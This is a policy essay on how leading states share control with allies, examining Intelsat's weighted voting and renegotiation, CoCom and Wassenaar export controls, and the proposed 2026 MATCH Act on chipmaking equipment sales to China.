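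Unanimity protects every member, including the leading state. It suits a regime with few members, or one whose members must each carry out the decisions through their own laws. CoCom used it to decide what to keep from the Soviet bloc, and the three governments that supervise Urenco use it too. In Intelsat, it would have allowed the Vatican, which was contributing $100,000 of the estimated $200 million cost, to stop a project to which the United States was contributing $122 million. Unanimity also favours members that want no change, so if the leading state already runs the system, it can veto an ally's attempt to change that.

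With one vote per state, the ten smallest founders could have outvoted the other nine while paying 5.7 percent of the costs. A leading state that expects to lose such votes will probably keep its money and technology out of the regime.

Weighting votes by contribution or use avoids this problem, but states may disagree over which to use. Weighting by contribution favours states that are rich or keen, while weighting by use favours states that depend on the system. Intelsat linked the two by basing quotas mainly on forecasts of each state's long-distance telephone traffic in 1968, so the heaviest expected users paid the most and had the most votes. The quotas still depended on which calls were counted. The forecasts included American domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, so traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American quota.

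A supermajority rule makes a leading state seek allied votes when it has enough votes to win a simple majority alone. The rule can also protect that state if its share later falls below half, because any member with more than a third of the votes can block a decision that requires two-thirds.

### Why Washington wanted partners

The United States did not need anyone else's money or technology to build the system. In 1962 Congress had created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global system with other countries. In June 1964 Comsat raised $200 million from investors, as much as the estimated cost of the whole system. It had ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed anything.

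Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives three main reasons why the United States wanted partners in Intelsat, the satellite consortium. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites and could expect a quick success there. Satellites that served developing countries would spread American influence and help keep those countries from turning communist. American officials also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build its own system. AT&T handled almost all American international calls, most of which went to Europe, and had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

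Washington needed some cooperation in any case. Other countries had to build ground stations or let American firms build them, and radio frequencies were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. Imposing a system on everyone else would also have been poor propaganda.

European governments were wary because satellites would compete with their cable and radio links, many of which ran to their colonies or former colonies. They considered threatening to build a rival system but dropped the idea after looking at their own technology. They decided instead to negotiate as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

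American officials kept the talks out of the United Nations because they expected developing countries to demand one vote per state and thought the Soviet Union might deliberately delay them. They also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The parties first met in Rome in February 1964 and opened the agreement for signature in August.

### What the founders agreed

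A committee of the larger contributors and groups of smaller ones governed the system. The agreement required the committee to try to act unanimously. If it could not, an ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States could supply alone. But on 14 listed matters, a decision needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, user charges, the terms for new members, and Comsat's fee.

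For some decisions, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. These were the choice of satellites for basic global coverage, planned for late 1967, and budgets, contracts and launches in the first phases of the programme. The allies could therefore block decisions on Comsat's fee or the rules of procedure indefinitely, but could block decisions on what to build first for only 60 days.

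Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1 percent, but the agreement's figure of 61 percent is more likely to be right. States that joined later could hold at most 17 percent of the quotas between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink proportionally to make room. If later members took all 17 percent, each founder would keep 83 percent of its original quota. The United States would then have 50.6 percent if it began with 61, but only 49.9 percent if it began with 60.1, which is below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent that Forethought reports.

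The cap on newcomers gave the United States a permanent majority on ordinary decisions, which was more than enough to protect its veto on the 14 listed matters. The other members could have decided one of those matters without the United States only if their combined votes had exceeded the American vote by 12.5, which would have required the American share to fall to 43.75 percent or less.

Comsat's position added to this control. The American company cast the United States' votes and also managed the system for all the members. As manager, it prepared the annual programmes and budgets, recommended the type of satellite, ran the tenders and signed the contracts. Only contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. The allies could reject Comsat's proposals, but they were usually reacting to plans it had drawn up.

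### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures how often a member's vote is decisive. A member is decisive in a coalition that has enough votes to pass a decision but would fall short if that member left. A member's index is the number of coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members. The index resembles the Shapley value, but counts coalitions instead of the orders in which members could join them.

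Intelsat's founders fell roughly into three blocs. The United States had 61 votes, the European states together had 30.5, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5.

| Decision | Votes needed | United States | Europe | Canada, Japan and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Important, first 60 days | 73.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Important, with the lower threshold after 60 days | 69.5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

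On ordinary decisions, the United States wins with or without the others, so only its votes are decisive. At the 12.5-point margin, a decision can pass with the votes of the United States and Europe, or of all three blocs. Both coalitions fail if either the United States or Europe leaves, so each of them accounts for two of the four cases in which a bloc's votes are decisive. The bloc of Canada, Japan and Australia accounts for none, because its votes and the American ones add up to only 69.5, which is too few to pass a decision without Europe.

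After 60 days, 69.5 is just enough, and the United States can win with either of the other blocs. It is decisive in all three winning coalitions, including the one that contains everybody. Europe is decisive only when it is the sole partner of the United States, and the same is true of the smallest bloc. That makes five marks, three of them American. (The Shapley value gives two thirds, one sixth and one sixth.)

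The 60-day delay moved power from Europe to the smallest bloc, and some to the United States, without changing anyone's votes. To block a decision in the first 60 days, objectors had to leave the United States with fewer than 12.5 of the 39 allied votes, so they needed more than 26.5. Europe had 30.5. It could still block without Italy's 2.2, but not if Britain, France or West Germany sided with the United States along with the smallest bloc. After 60 days, objectors needed more than 30.5 votes, so Europe could no longer block a decision alone.

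European governments knew this from the start of any dispute. Their agreement was worth about as much to the United States as avoiding a two-month delay. That mattered in a programme with a tight schedule, but a lasting veto would have given them much more leverage. Canada, Japan and Australia only had to wait. Their position was fragile too, because the United States needed all three unless it could find a few European votes. Britain, the largest ally, was a tenth of a point short of being able to supply the 8.5 alone.

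These results all assume that the 19 founders are the only members. As newcomers joined and the founders' quotas shrank, Canada, Japan and Australia together fell below 8.5 votes. If newcomers had taken up all 17 points and voted as a bloc, the United States could have passed an important decision with either their votes or Europe's 25.3. Europe would therefore have lost its power to block, even at the higher threshold. The index would have been 3/5 for the United States, 1/5 each for Europe and the newcomers, and zero for Canada, Japan and Australia, both before and after the 60 days. This is an extreme case, because the newcomers were too varied to act as one bloc, but an ally negotiating a blocking share should still ask how new members would affect it.

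### What the index leaves out

According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The votes may still have mattered, because members could predict how a vote would go and may have settled on roughly that result to avoid the unpleasantness of holding one. Or they may have agreed because they all wanted a working satellite system, whatever the quotas.

The index also treats every coalition as equally likely and every decision as equally important. In practice, members divided differently from one issue to the next. At a 1969 conference on the consortium's future, Malaysia opposed separate regional satellites because they would take rich countries' profitable traffic away from the global system. Malaysia's position was close to the American one and opposed to that of several European governments, even though small states and Europeans both wanted to reduce American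 control. Its statement appears in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

The index's most serious omission is probably control of the agenda. Comsat, as manager, drew up the options, and the committee could approve only what reached it. Europe could turn down one satellite design, but it had much less chance of getting the committee to adopt another that Comsat had not recommended. An index of one half for both the United States and Europe therefore overstates how equal they were on important decisions.

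### Early control for later influence

The 1964 terms were temporary. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The permanent arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the money already invested, and give all parties a chance to help set general policy.

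Forethought describes these promises as concessions that American negotiators expected to make in return for early control. Both sides thought that the American technological lead would shrink and Europe's bargaining position would improve. The United States accepted this because it cared most about the first decisions, above all the type of satellite. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and can work with simpler ground stations. This suited both developing countries and the American armed forces. Once the members had launched these satellites and built matching stations, later votes were unlikely to reverse the choice. The system reached every inhabited continent in 1969, the year the talks began.

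Intelsat then had 67 members. Abbott Washburn, a senior American negotiator, later recalled that for six years Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States", and that the talks were about whether and how to make it international. The Swiss delegation pointed out that about half of the International Telecommunication Union's members had not joined under the existing terms. Canada wanted an assembly of all governments, a smaller governing body, and a management body within the organisation, which would end Comsat's role.

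*Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* (1967), a collection of negotiating papers that runs to 1969, sets out the American aims. Washington offered to limit any member to 50 percent of the votes and to require two thirds for all substantive decisions. This was a concession because the United States, with 50 percent, would need another 16.7 percentage points from its partners to pass a measure, instead of 12.5. But with half the votes it could still block any decision that required two thirds. The October 1967 proposal also required two thirds of the investment shares to replace the manager, so the United States could have kept Comsat in place for as long as it liked. In a position paper of February 1969, Washington still wanted Comsat to remain manager "for the foreseeable future".

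The negotiations took two more years. A compromise proposal from Japan and Australia, two of the three states that Washington had brought in as a counterweight in 1964, became the basis for the final text. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) went further than the Americans had offered.

| Terms | Most votes the United States could cast | Allied votes it needed on important matters | Could it block alone? |
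|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 agreement | 61% | 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | Yes |
| American proposal, 1967 | 50% | 16.7 points | Yes |
| 1971 agreement | 40% | 26.7 points, from at least three other governors | Not if all but three governors disagreed |

(For 1967 and 1971, the table assumes that the United States has the maximum vote allowed.)

A new Board of Governors, with about 20 seats, made the main operating decisions. A substantive decision passed if it had the support of at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors, however few votes they held. The United States, with 40 percent of the votes, could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to join it to block the second.

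Two provisions helped the smallest members. If a governor's share exceeded 40 percent, the excess was divided equally among the other governors rather than in proportion to their own shares. With an American share of 52 percent on a board of 20, each of the other 19 would have gained about 0.63 points. That would have raised a 1.5-point vote by over 40 percent but a 10-point vote by only about 6 percent. Groups of at least five small members from one region could also claim a seat, even if they had invested very little, up to a total of five such seats. Their governors had tiny votes by share, but each counted as much as any other governor when a decision needed the support of all but three.

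Every government also had one vote in an Assembly, which needed a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. The Assembly could amend the treaty and confirm the chief executive, but on general policy it could mostly only recommend, and the board, where votes were weighted, kept control of budgets and contracts. Small states therefore had an equal vote mainly on matters where the large contributors had little to lose.

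Voting shares on the board now depended on actual use instead of a forecast made years earlier. Management passed from Comsat to an international staff under a director general, in a transition that lasted until 1979. Comsat had managed the system for about 15 years, so the United States kept control of management well beyond the period it had bargained for in 1964.

The 1964 promise to renegotiate was weaker than it looked, because the interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The target date was January 1970, but the new agreement took effect only on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). The agreement needed approval from two thirds of the existing members, including states with two thirds of the quotas. The United States still had more than half the quotas,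 so it could have kept its old position by refusing to join.

It is hard to say why the United States didn't refuse. By then, it had made the decisions it cared about most. It had also made a public promise, and breaking it would have damaged the international support that was one of the consortium's main purposes. The Soviet Union had proposed a rival organisation in 1968, and European governments were working on their own satellites, so a refusal would also have given the other members a reason to turn to these alternatives.

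The trade made sense for both sides if the American lead shrank. Allies that accept poor terms now in return for new talks later are betting that they will have more bargaining power by then. If the leading state pulls further ahead, they may end up with the same terms or worse. A fixed expiry date for the interim terms would give the allies more leverage than a duty to negotiate, but it would also put at risk whatever they had paid for.

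### Competition and privatisation

Votes in Intelsat became less valuable as members gained alternatives to its system. The 1971 agreement let groups of members set up separate satellites after consulting the Assembly, whose findings were only recommendations. Europe's own system, Eutelsat, was operating by the early 1980s. In 1984 the Reagan administration allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988. Competition forced prices down in rich countries, and because Intelsat had to charge every member the same rates, it lost revenue in poor ones too. *Communication Breakdown* (Katkin, 2005) reports that by 2000 Intelsat owned only 19 of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in orbit.

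The United States' share of the votes had fallen with its share of use, to about a fifth in the 1990s. It could no longer block a two-thirds decision alone, but it still had great influence over Intelsat's future because the consortium wanted to sell services to American customers. A U.S. Senate committee called it imperative to privatise Intelsat as rapidly as possible. In 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which required privatisation and restricted the new services Intelsat could offer in the United States until it privatised. With the Cold War over, the American government had less reason to maintain a public system for developing countries, and other rich members no longer defended the old arrangement.

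In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company, which investors bought for $5 billion in January 2005. Governments kept a small treaty organisation to make sure the company kept serving poor countries that had no other international link. Katkin thinks these countries are unlikely to lose service, because the company's contracts guarantee it and American law protects the company's ability to provide it. But the treaty organisation no longer has any satellites, so its members can now vote only on how to supervise the company's system.

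## Agreeing what not to sell: joint export controls

Intelsat's board could carry out its own decisions because the consortium owned the satellites and signed the contracts. When allies agree to keep technology from an adversary, each government has to enforce the common decisions through its own licensing and customs officials, often against the wishes of its exporters.

A joint export control has five steps, and an ally can have a say at each.

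1. Agreeing the list. Members choose which goods, buyers or uses to control. An ally may propose items or block changes.
2. Licensing sales. Officials decide on each application. An ally normally does this for its own firms, unless another state claims the right to license them too.
3. Granting exceptions. Someone permits a sale that the list would otherwise rule out. An ally may be able to veto other members' exceptions as well as request its own.
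4. Detecting breaches. The exporter's own government usually has the licence files and the power to search offices, so the others depend on its willingness to look.
5. Punishing breaches. The exporter's government can prosecute, or another member can close its own market to the firm.

### CoCom's unwritten rules

The United States and several Western European governments set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in November 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. By the end, its 17 members were every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Officials met in an annex of the American embassy in Paris and kept their proceedings secret. CoCom had no treaty, so governments did not need a vote in parliament, which helped in France and Italy, where the communist parties were large. Without a treaty, members also had no legal duty to one another.

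The committee kept three lists, for arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Members had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item, or to allow an exception for a sensitive one. They could approve sales of less sensitive items on their own and report them. Any ally could therefore veto a sensitive sale by any other member, including the United States, a power no ally has over American chip sales today.

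Britain showed the limits of the unanimity rule. During the Korean War the members had adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, and Washington later refused to relax them as far as Britain wanted. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the same controls to both countries, and most of the other members soon followed. The United States had a veto, but it could not make British officials refuse licences, and it did not punish Britain.

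Exceptions also made the embargo looser than the lists suggested. In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, and the committee approved most requests. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the members agreed to stop granting exceptions for sensitive sales to the Soviet Union. This policy lasted until 1989.

To stop goods from being diverted through third countries, members used import certificates. A buyer in Belgium, for example, asked its government for a certificate and promised not to re-export the goods without permission. The seller's government could then ask for proof that the goods had arrived. The system worked reasonably well against middlemen but did little to stop an exporter that lied to its own government about what it was selling.

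### The Toshiba and Kongsberg case

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controllers. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines were a simpler type that CoCom did not restrict.

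An employee of a trading firm involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985. CoCom had no investigators, so it passed the letter to Tokyo, where the ministry questioned the company and accepted its denial. Japanese police made arrests only in 1987, after American officials had pressed the case with their own evidence. The Americans blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the Soviet navy had begun building quieter boats before the machines arrived.

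A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine ¥2 million, or about $16,000, for its part in a deal worth about $17 million. The American reaction was much more costly. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from both companies. American firms that relied on Toshiba parts then lobbied against a broad ban, and Congress passed a narrower law in 1988. It banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years, but the parent company's punishment was mostly limited to a ban on government contracts.

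The threat of a broad ban had already changed allied behaviour. In September 1987, while the ban was still before Congress, Japan raised its maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. It also hired more licensing staff, and Norway tightened its law. The punishment depended on access to the American market, and CoCom had no part in it.

### Design or circumstances?

CoCom's basic rules hardly changed in 45 years, but the strictness of its controls did. Members cut the lists sharply in 1954, after Stalin's death and the Korean armistice. They granted exceptions generously during the détente of the 1970s and became stricter after the invasion of Afghanistan. In March 1994, with the Soviet Union gone, they closed the committee. Members' changing views of the Soviet threat explain these shifts fairly well, whereas unanimity and informality can't, because both stayed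 the same throughout.

American aid probably mattered in the first years. A 1951 law, the Battle Act, required the president to cut off aid to any country that knowingly let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc, unless he decided that doing so would harm American security. No president ever cut off an ally under it. The threat alone may have worked, but the embargo lasted for decades after most of the aid had ended. The United States could still restrict access to its market, as it did with Toshiba.

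CoCom's design influenced what its members controlled. Any member could block an addition, so the lists tended to stay close to goods with a clear military use. Governments also find a short list easier to defend to their exporters. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that CoCom worked best when Washington accepted a narrow list and held its own exporters to the same rules. A shared fear of the Soviet Union was probably necessary for cooperation, but the allies still argued for years about trucks, computers and gas pipelines.

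The pipeline dispute was also an early test of extraterritorial control. In June 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms using American licences, to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The British and French governments ordered their firms to deliver anyway. Washington penalised several firms, then lifted the ban in November. European governments had been willing to keep weapons technology from Moscow, but they wanted the gas, and their companies would have borne most of the cost of the ban.

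### Wassenaar: notice without a veto

When the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, its members kept the consensus rule for the control lists but gave up the veto over one another's sales. The founding text gives each government "sole responsibility" for its own transfer decisions.

The members are left with an exchange of information. Suppose the Netherlands refuses to sell a sensitive machine to a buyer, and within three years Japan approves an essentially identical sale to the same buyer. Japan should notify the other members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. A government may dislike admitting that it undercut an ally, but the notice comes after the decision, and the Netherlands can only complain.

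Russia's membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement became a much bigger problem after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, because it could block additions that nearly all the other members wanted. Some of them began to adopt the same controls under national law instead. In September 2024 the United States did this for certain quantum computers and chip technologies, and let exporters ship many of them without a licence to countries with equivalent rules. This gave allies a commercial reason to match the US controls, but no vote on what they covered. A year later the European Commission added items to the EU list that Wassenaar had been unable to adopt. The result resembles a new regime without meetings, in which a government that wants to influence the rules has to do so in private talks before the others publish theirs.

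### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The American chip controls of October 2022 left Dutch and Japanese toolmakers free to sell China much of what American firms could not. Officials of the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July, and the Netherlands did the same on 1 September for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines and some other tools. The immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet machines, which ASML had never been able to ship to China. Neither government named China in its rules.

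Because the allies took time to agree, the Japanese rules took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch rules 329 days after. Chinese chipmakers bought many chipmaking machines in the meantime and kept buying older models afterwards. In some quarters of 2023 and 2024, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales.

The delay was partly legal. EU law lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item that may be used in weapons of mass destruction or, in a country under an arms embargo, for military purposes. Neither condition clearly covers an ordinary commercial chip factory, so the Dutch government used a separate power to put items on a national list for reasons of public security. Other EU governments may apply that list to their own exporters but don't have to. None of these powers resembles the American rules on what citizens may do abroad, which leaves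 a gap in servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still maintain tools in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, while their American competitors cannot. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and parts, so a ban on servicing would affect machines that China already has.

The United States has filled some of these gaps by claiming authority over foreign goods. Normally a foreign product going to China needs an American licence only if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. In October 2023 the Commerce Department lowered that threshold to zero for certain lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, which brought two older ASML models under American licensing. In September 2024 the Dutch government required its own licence for the same models, so ASML could apply to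 it instead of to the American government. The Netherlands regained the decision over these exports only by adopting a control that the United States had already imposed.

The wider American rule of December 2024, which covered foreign tools containing almost any chip, made this exchange explicit. It exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Exempt countries could keep licensing their own firms' exports as long as American officials were satisfied with the results.

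### What the MATCH Act covers

The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would turn that practice into law, with deadlines. It applies to equipment that China and a few other adversaries cannot make for themselves in sufficient quantity and quality. Quantity is sufficient if it meets three quarters of these countries' combined current demand, and quality is sufficient if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would use the adversary's tool as readily as the market leader's. The bill also names specific equipment, including all deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools, which cut features into very cold silicon wafers.

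Two kinds of restriction then apply. The first covers this equipment anywhere in China, except in existing factories that foreign companies own and run, an exception that protects the South Korean and Taiwanese firms that already make chips there. The second covers nearly everything under American jurisdiction if it is going to an advanced Chinese chip factory, to a Chinese toolmaker, or to one of five named companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Senate bill extends the second restriction to any firm with a joint research agreement with one of those five. Read literally, this could cover a factory in Europe whose owner does research with Huawei.

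Servicing includes installation, repair, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting. An ally would have to require a licence for any servicing at the restricted factories. Under the Senate version, it would also have to refuse those licences as a matter of policy.

The original House bill also gave allies 150 days to adopt such controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered for the Foreign Affairs Committee's April session, gave them more time and softened several terms.

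| Term | Senate bill, April 2026 | House committee text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American agencies list the equipment and factories | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Agencies tell Congress how the talks are going | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
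| Policy on applications to sell | Refuse | Presume refusal |
| Policy on servicing at restricted factories | Licence needed, refuse | Licence needed |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the Dutch and Japanese governments moved only as fast as they did in 2023, the Netherlands would miss even the later House deadline, and Japan would meet it only with the extension. Both now have the necessary lists and officials, so they could probably move faster. They would also have to regulate servicing, where their legal powers are weakest.

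Under both texts, an extension requires American officials to certify that the ally is taking concrete, verifiable steps. They must also tell Congress what they have done to stop China from stockpiling equipment during the delay. This reporting requirement is there because of Chinese buying in 2023.

### Passing the test, or failing it

An ally's policies need only have the "same practical effect" as the American rules, so a Dutch list that never mentions China could qualify if Dutch officials refused licences for the same exports. This sensibly allows for differences between legal systems, but American officials decide what counts as the same effect, and the ally has no right of appeal under either text.

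The two texts differ on what happens if those officials do not act. The Senate bill extends American controls to an ally's exports only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands might withhold the certification, although it would then miss the deadline. The House text requires new controls unless officials certify that every allied supplier has complied, and those controls cover equipment from the countries that officials have listed as falling short.

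In either case, the Commerce Department would license the ally's exports directly or restrict essential American components. Restricting components could be enough for ASML, because its American subsidiary near San Diego makes the light sources for its immersion machines. Under the House text, the department would also have to write to the heads of the foreign companies, explaining their obligations and the penalties for ignoring them.

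If an ally later adopts adequate controls, the United States may lift its own. If American officials then find that the ally has materially weakened its controls, they have 60 days to restore the American ones. The House text counts lenient licensing as weakening, so American officials would have to keep monitoring how the ally handles license applications.

A later version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have officials draw up the equipment list "in consultation with United States partners and allies". It would also allow them to keep their certifications confidential, which might help an ally that wants to comply without publicising it to Beijing. Allies would still have little say. The table compares this arrangement with the older ones.

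| Step | CoCom | Wassenaar | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Any member could block a change | Any member can block a change | American officials decide, after consulting allies in the June House version |
| Licences | Each government | Each government | Each government if it passes the American test, otherwise Washington |
| Exceptions | Any member could block a sensitive one | Each government alone | Allies may grant few without failing the test |
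| Detection | Each government | Each government | Allied governments, with American officials watching them |
| Punishment | Each government, and the United States through its market | Each government | The United States as well, where its controls apply |

### The sponsors and the objectors

*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) argues for the bill on two grounds. The first is that American controls are stricter than allied ones, so Dutch and Japanese firms can replace American suppliers in China. The second is that China uses front companies to get round controls on named companies, which a countrywide ban would make pointless. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says allies have been able to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". He has a point, because an ally that keeps selling benefits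 from American restraint both through its own security and through the customers its firms gain from American competitors.

The House text forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. This openly commercial motive makes the security argument harder for allies to trust. European governments may see the provision much as they saw the conditions on the Symphonie satellites, as security policy that also protects an American industry.

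The costs would be uneven. Chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese one and the third largest American one, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a supporter of the bill quoted by Ricketts's office. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

Dutch objections go back to the first round of talks. In January 2023 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would not simply sign what Washington had put in front of it. Dutch governments have since insisted on deciding case by case, based on their own view of national security. Germany could also be affected, because German firms make optics and lasers for ASML. Under the House text, American officials would have to consider including these parts. If they included them, Germany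 would count as an allied supplier and face the same deadline as the Netherlands.

The EU as a whole objects partly on principle, as it has long held that foreign laws with extraterritorial reach violate international law. It also worries that Washington can settle matters with The Hague or Berlin separately, because member states control national security even though the Union sets trade policy. The Commission warned in 2024 that a patchwork of national controls would split the single market and weaken Europe's voice. These objections are weaker while EU governments can't agree on a common control of their own.

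China also objects to the bill. Its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An ally would have to consider Chinese retaliation along with its lost sales.

Allies can also point to what the United States sells. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the most advanced of the approved models. Still, it is awkward for the United States to ask the Dutch to stop selling machines for making AI chips while it licenses sales of the chips. Mastanduno's argument about CoCom applies here. Under the present arrangements, no ally can veto the American sales.

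### The bill in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The House approved its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support chip controls have, because most of the Democrats who voted no were objecting to the war with Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

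By late November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two related bills. Negotiators had softened the ban on servicing so that ASML and others could still maintain restricted tools if they got American permission. One of the related bills would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would address part of the complaint about American sales. At that point Congress had yet to publish the combined defence bill or vote on it, so the allies' deadline was still uncertain.

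The change on servicing may matter more than it seems. A Dutch company could keep its service business in China only if American officials granted a licence. That gives the Dutch government a continuing reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department, whereas a flat ban would have left it with nothing to ask for.

### A club of supplier states

Some specialists would replace both Wassenaar's consensus and American compulsion with a smaller regime. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed one among close allies that make the important technologies. It would leave out Russia, and its purposes could extend beyond weapons to strategic competition and human rights.

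An export control club for chipmaking equipment could be very small. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Germany make most of the critical tools and parts, and South Korea and Taiwan would bring a growing equipment industry and the largest customers. Taiwan is not in Wassenaar, and few governments would sign a treaty with it. An informal arrangement like CoCom would help, because officials could coordinate control lists without settling Taiwan's status.

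Members of a joint export control regime would still have to agree on a list of what not to sell, which is harder than agreeing on who belongs. A ban on older lithography machines would cost the Netherlands a great deal and Germany somewhat less, and might cost the United States very little. Park argues that the uneven losses of allied firms must be offset. Otherwise, the state with the most to lose has a reason to block the list or, if it can't, to enforce it slowly.

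Besides paying cash, the United States could compensate allies by promising to buy more of their equipment, giving their firms a share of its chip subsidies, or funding joint research. Both versions of the MATCH Act would have officials assess incentives for allies, but neither provides any money. The Senate bill describes an agreement that includes such incentives as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

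Working out how much to pay would be difficult. Lost sales overstate the harm, because a company that loses a sale may sell the machine to someone else or save the cost of building it. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, far below the 2024 peak, but its total sales have grown since that peak. A compensation scheme would have to estimate what China would have bought, using figures from the firm that wants the payment. It could also encourage governments to exaggerate their planned sales. Paying shareholders of one of Europe's most valuable companies would be hard to explain to American taxpayers, so help with new orders or research is more likely than cash.

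### A vote, a payment or a threat

An invented example shows how these methods differ. A broad control would cost the ally's firms 9 in profit each year. The added security would be worth 4 to the ally and 12 to the leading state. A narrower control, which leaves out some older machines, would cost the firms 4 and bring security worth 3 to the ally and 9 to the leading state.

| | Ally's gain | Leading state's gain | Together |
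|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad control | 4 − 9 = −5 | 12 | 7 |
| Narrow control | 3 − 4 = −1 | 9 | 8 |
| Narrow control with a payment of 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Broad control with a payment of 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

An ally with a veto and no compensation would refuse both controls. A vote alone doesn't make a bad deal worth accepting, although the talks it leads to may reveal that the narrow control is better value. If the leading state pays the ally 2, the ally accepts the narrow control and both sides gain. The leading state could also pay 6 to have the broad control accepted, but it would gain less than it would from the narrow one.

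Compulsion gives the leading state more each year than the paid agreement, but it also gives allied firms a reason to replace the American parts. If the leading state can withhold components and so impose a loss of 6 a year on a defiant ally, the ally will accept the broad control and its loss of 5. The leading state then gets 12 a year and pays nothing, compared with 7 a year under the paid agreement. If allied firms took two years to replace the parts, the leading state would collect 24 before losing its leverage, and the paid agreement would exceed that total in its fourth year. If replacement took ten years, compulsion would yield much more.

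For lithography, ten years may be a better estimate. ASML can't easily replace its American light sources, which helps explain why compulsion is more likely to work now than it was in 1982. Smaller toolmakers with fewer American parts could replace them sooner. The example also leaves out damage to other cooperation, which an American administration might care about when it next wanted European help.

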